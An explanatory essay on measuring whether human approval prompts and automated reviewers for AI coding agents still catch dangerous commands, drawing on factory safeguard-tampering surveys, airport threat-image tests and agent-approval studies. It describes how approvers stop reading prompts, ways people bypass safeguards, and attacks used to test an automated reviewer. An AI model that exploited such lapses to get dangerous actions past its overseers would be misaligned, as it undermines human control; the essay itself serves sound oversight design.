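If the engineer and her colleague spend ten minutes each on the request, the company saves six minutes compared with approving every deletion, and she can sleep through the night. If she has to wait two days for an answer, she will be tempted to use bypass mode. If an administrator has locked that mode, she could run the deletions under her own login or install a different agent on her laptop. Either workaround would leave the company with less protection than granting her request, and perhaps with no log.

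Surveys of German factories give some idea of how common tampering with safeguards can become. EUROGIP's *Germany* reports that a 2019–2022 survey of 840 workplace safety specialists found tampering with protective devices on more than a quarter of machines. The survey linked this to about 10,000 injuries a year. An earlier report described by DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurance organisation, put the share at 37% or more of stationary machines. Both figures are experts' estimates, so the difference between them doesn't prove that tampering has become less common.

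According to DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards*, people most often defeat a machine's protective device because it makes their work difficult, for example by preventing them from cleaning or adjusting the machine. Rules alone are unlikely to solve that. Managers matter too, because the survey found more accidents where they tolerated frequent tampering, though part of that link may exist because badly run factories have more accidents for other reasons.

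A company could look for the same problem by comparing how many official requests and bypass-mode sessions it has. Few requests might mean that employees seldom need to switch the safeguard off, or that they have found a quicker way to do it. Anthropic says that prompts were pushing engineers at Gusto, a payroll software company, towards bypassing the checks entirely, and that Gusto adopted auto mode to stop this. This is a customer's story in a product announcement, but the approach is reasonable, because people have less reason to switch off an automated reviewer that rarely interrupts them.

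Another option is to make mistakes reversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and with fewer interruptions. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. These results come from the paper's own tests, and a file system can't undo a sent email or a leaked password. For work on local files, though, YoloFS could remove much of the reason people ask to switch the prompts off.

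## Testing whether a check still works

A company that keeps some of its approval prompts needs to test whether they still stop dangerous commands. Its logs will usually record how many checks people completed, how many actions they approved and how many reason fields they filled in, but these counts can look good long after people have stopped reading the prompts.

If 2 in 1,000 commands are dangerous, users who approve 97% of prompts could be refusing every dangerous command and 2.8% of the safe ones, or no dangerous commands and 3.0% of the safe ones.

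A change in the approval rate is also hard to interpret. *Shall We Approve?* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3% by August 2026. Users may have become less careful, agents may have proposed fewer bad commands, or people with riskier work may have moved to auto mode.

Counting refusals doesn't show on its own whether a check works. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked at least one command in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer is effective. It may be, but a reviewer that blocked only harmless commands could produce the same figure.

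Asking people how seriously they take the risk is also an unreliable way to test a check. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 62% of developers were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, but more concerned developers weren't consistently more careful in their approvals.

### Known cases, time and true reasons

Testers need commands known to be safe as well as commands known to be dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* provides both by pairing dangerous commands with safe twins. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make` in both versions, but the command does harm in only one.

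Giving automated reviewers a prediction of a command's effects reduced harm but not needless blocks, while showing them its actual effects reduced both. Testing with the twins revealed this difference, which a count of disasters would have missed.

Both rates matter for people too. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of cases, but in only 20.8% did they do so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Many of the other perfect scores came partly from blocking nearly everything.

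Even the 20.8% may overstate the players' ability. A run averaged about ten decisions, including three or four threats, and someone with a two-in-three chance of catching each threat would catch them all in about a quarter of runs. The players also knew they were being tested, and about a third of the commands were threats, so their average catch rate of 66% is a poor guide to anyone's performance at work.

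How long people take to approve something is useful evidence mainly when the time is very short. Someone who approves a 300-character command in half a second can't have read it, but a two-minute delay could mean that they studied it carefully or that they were away from the screen.

A company can also pick written reasons at random, perhaps 50 a month, and have someone check whether they are true. If a user wrote that they had opened an archive, for example, its access log would help show whether they had. Reasons too vague to check, such as "needed for task", should go into a separate category, because counting them as true would reward people for writing them.

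### Fictional bombs in real bags

Seeded tests plant harmless errors to see whether a check catches them, and airports have used them for many years. Real bombs are so rare that an airport can't judge its security screeners by waiting for one. With threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software immediately reveals that the item was not real, and the screener examines the bag again without it. If the screener reports something the software did not add, staff search the bag.

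In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added a threat to 2.9% of images, and the screeners knew it was monitoring them.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners found the items in 79% of nearly 1,200 tests. Those who scored higher on the fictional threats also did better in the covert tests, with nearly 50% higher odds of success for each standard deviation increase in score. The scores therefore give some indication of how well a screener detects real objects. But screeners detected fictional threats more often than real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real bombs.

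One reason is that some fictional threats are too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and found 34% of them unrealistic. A bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it.

The bag an item is hidden in seems to matter more than the technical flaws. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners in a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. They estimated that removing one common flaw, items lying at an odd angle, would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out the simplest bags lowered detection by about 10 percentage points.

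Threat images should also improve performance by making threats less rare and giving screeners regular feedback, but it is less certain that they do. Detection of fictional threats rose over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may just have learned to recognise the images, since each type of machine drew on about 1,000 and the airport replaced as few as 10% of them a year. The study had no comparison group working without the images.

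The tests can reveal a decline in detection that a count of screened bags would not show. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more fictional threats after ten minutes. Detection fell by 2% at first and then faster.

### How seeded tests go wrong

Screeners who see only fictional images of threats may assume that a bag is safe once the software reports that it didn't add one. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping covert tests with real objects as well.

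People find out about covert tests, which makes the results less reliable. The US Transportation Security Administration hired a contractor to repeat tests that local staff had run at 40 airports. According to *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), screeners did worse when the contractor tested them, and officials already suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Managers who test their own teams also have a reason to want good results.

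A test can also stop without anyone at headquarters noticing. Grover found that TSA had no process for checking whether every airport sent in its threat-image results. In fiscal year 2013, nearly 14% of airports sent none. Some airports had switched the images off for long periods because the software didn't work with new X-ray machines.

GAO's *Aviation Security* reports that TSA later decided the images helped keep screeners vigilant but were little help in designing their training. This makes sense if a missed image shows only that someone missed it. A company would learn more from a missed prompt if it immediately asked the user what they had thought the command would do.

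Staff may also resent the tests. Bassetti's *Airport security contradictions* (2017), a two-year study of an Italian airport, found that changes to threat image projection had unforeseen effects that could increase workers' resistance.

### Planting prompts for people who approve AI actions

Anthropic's study, in which only the text of the prompt changed, is a good model for seeded tests of approvers. Suppose an agent asks to delete a temporary folder. The software instead shows the user a command that would delete the customer database, but it can't run this command whatever the user clicks. As soon as the user answers, the software reveals the test and shows the real request for a fresh decision. The agent shouldn't see the planted command or the user's answer, because a refusal could make it change its plan.

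The company should plant safe commands as well, including some that look alarming. Otherwise users could pass every test by refusing anything unusual. It should also vary the dangerous commands, because players of Wauters's game missed only about 12% of the obviously destructive ones. A test made up of those would overstate how well people detect a harmless-looking script or a login with too many rights.

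The tests also need new material. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks to help improve auto mode, then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The improved version caught about half of the new attacks that the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Testing only on the first set could not have shown whether the improvement carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Reusing test items is also a problem when testing people, because they can memorise them.

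Planted prompts involve deception, even if users know to expect tests. If 1% of prompts are planted dangers and 0.2% are real ones, five in six dangerous prompts will be tests. Users may start to treat dangerous prompts as a game. They may also blame the agent for commands it never proposed, or wake a colleague over an incident that didn't happen. Revealing each test immediately limits this harm, but some users will still feel tricked.

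If the company punishes people for failing these tests, they have a strong incentive to refuse too often, warn one another or turn the prompts off. It would be better to tell staff about the programme, give them feedback privately and use the combined results to improve the prompts.

Companies can test whether people defer to an AI without deliberately introducing a danger. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favour. With two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time, so this suggests a strong influence. It doesn't mean they would have accepted an error, because following advice does little harm when more than one answer is reasonable.

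### How many tests are enough

A handful of planted prompts can give a very misleading result. If people catch a share *c* of *n* independent tests, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*c* × (1 − *c*) / *n*).

With 20 tests and a true catch rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way, so a team could easily score 40% one month and 60% the next even if its true catch rate stayed the same. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 96 tests. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because someone who catches 86% of dangerous commands still has a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 20.

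Detecting a decline takes more tests than many companies would expect. Suppose the catch rate falls from 17% to 5%, as it did during sessions in Anthropic's study. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed at each stage is about

7.85 × (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.17 − 0.05)² ≈ 103.

The 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. The formula assumes that the results are independent, as they would roughly be if 103 different people each took one test at each stage. Ten tests from each of ten people would provide less information, because each person tends to pass most or fail most, depending on how careful they are. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's results, the company would need nearly twice as many tests.

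False refusals are rarer, so measuring them takes even more tests. A company needs to test about 1,100 safe commands to estimate a rate of 3% to within one percentage point.

Comparing individuals is harder still. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. Reaching 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score affects someone's job, took 214 threats on average. A developer who sees 100 prompts a day, one of them planted, would need about ten months of work to reach 214, and their habits may have changed by then. A company with 100 such developers could collect that many in just over two days, so planted prompts are much better for judging a prompt than for judging the person who answers it.

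### When a prompt is worth asking

These measurements can help a company decide which prompts to keep. A prompt is worth asking when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *t* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*.

Here *p* is the share of such actions that are dangerous, *c* is the additional share of dangerous actions the prompt stops, and *L* is the loss avoided by stopping one. On the other side, *t* is the loss from asking, *f* is the additional share of safe actions that people wrongly refuse, and *D* is the loss from each wrong refusal.

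The table works through two examples. All the values are invented except the 17%, which is the early-session catch rate from Anthropic's study.

| | Routine file edit | Irreversible deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Share dangerous (*p*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Added catch rate (*c*) | 17% | 17% |
| Loss avoided (*L*) | 30 minutes | 24 hours |
| Cost of asking (*t*) | 5 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Added false refusals (*f*) | 1% | 5% |
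| Cost of a wrong refusal (*D*) | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Expected benefit per prompt | 0.03 seconds | 294 seconds |
| Expected cost per prompt | 5.6 seconds | 89 seconds |

The prompt for a file edit takes more than 180 times as much time as it saves. Even if users caught every dangerous edit, it would save only 0.18 seconds, so better wording could not make it worthwhile. The deletion prompt saves more than three times as much time as it takes, but only while users still read it.

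Suppose, for illustration, that the catch rate starts at 17% and falls by the same proportion with each prompt, reaching 5% after 50.

| Earlier prompts | Catch rate for the deletion | Benefit | Worth asking at a cost of 89 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 294 seconds | Yes |
| 25 | 9% | 159 seconds | Yes |
| 50 | 5% | 86 seconds | No, but only just |
| 100 | 1.5% | 25 seconds | No |

The deletion is equally dangerous in every row. Fifty file-edit prompts beforehand would take up 280 seconds, counting needless refusals, and reduce the benefit of the deletion prompt by 207 seconds. Applying the rule to one prompt at a time leaves out this reduction. If the prompts themselves cause the decline, a company that removed the file-edit prompts might find the deletion prompt worth keeping all day.

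The answer also depends on the other safeguards. If an automated reviewer already stops most dangerous deletions, *c* counts only the additional ones the person catches. If only 1 in 500 deletions were dangerous, the benefit in the first row would drop to 29 seconds, and the prompt would not be worth asking even then.

A company may know less than such precise figures suggest. The deletion prompt breaks even at a catch rate of about 5%. With only 20 planted prompts and a true rate of 17%, the margin of error is about 16 points, so the company couldn't be confident that the deletion prompt was worth keeping. The rule also works badly where an error could kill someone or destroy the company, because it treats one enormous loss as equal to many small delays.

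### An experiment with clicks, delays, speech and written reasons

The main question is whether saying something aloud or writing a reason helps people approve an agent's actions more carefully, and whether the benefit lasts. A company with many developers could test this by randomly assigning each developer to one of four checks for 12 weeks. The developers would work on their own projects and see the check only when a safeguard held a command.

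The first group would just click "allow" or "refuse". The second would have to wait before choosing. The third would say aloud what they expected the command to change, and the fourth would write down why it should or shouldn't go ahead. All four groups would see the same information. Any added step would come before the choice, so that refusing wouldn't be easier than approving. The wait should last about as long as the speaking and writing take. If the written reason then worked better than the wait, extra time alone couldn't explain the difference.

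Each developer would get one planted dangerous command in the first week, one in the fourth and one in the twelfth, along with several safe ones. Some of the dangers should be visible in the command, and others should be detectable only by checking the target or what the agent did earlier, since a spoken check may help only with the visible ones.

Suppose developers in the click group catch 14% of the planted dangers and the researchers want to detect an increase to 24%. Adjusting for three comparisons with the click group, they would need about 320 developers per group, or nearly 1,300 in total. That is not much larger than Anthropic's study, though keeping people enrolled for 12 weeks would be harder. To detect a rise in false refusals from 3% to 6%, they would need about 1,000 safe commands per group at each stage, or about three per developer.

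The researchers should keep developers who switch the prompts off in the results, and count as missed any planted danger those developers were due to see afterwards. Otherwise a tiresome check could look successful because the most impatient developers had stopped using it. The researchers should also record how long each check takes and whether the spoken and written statements were true.

If a check raised refusals of safe and dangerous commands equally, it would only have made people more cautious. If writing a reason helped in the first week but worked no better than a click in the twelfth, it would have become a habit like the other checks. Detecting a decline in its advantage might take more developers than detecting the initial advantage, because researchers would be comparing two uncertain differences. A smaller trial could start with just the click and the written reason, and would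 need about 240 developers in each group.
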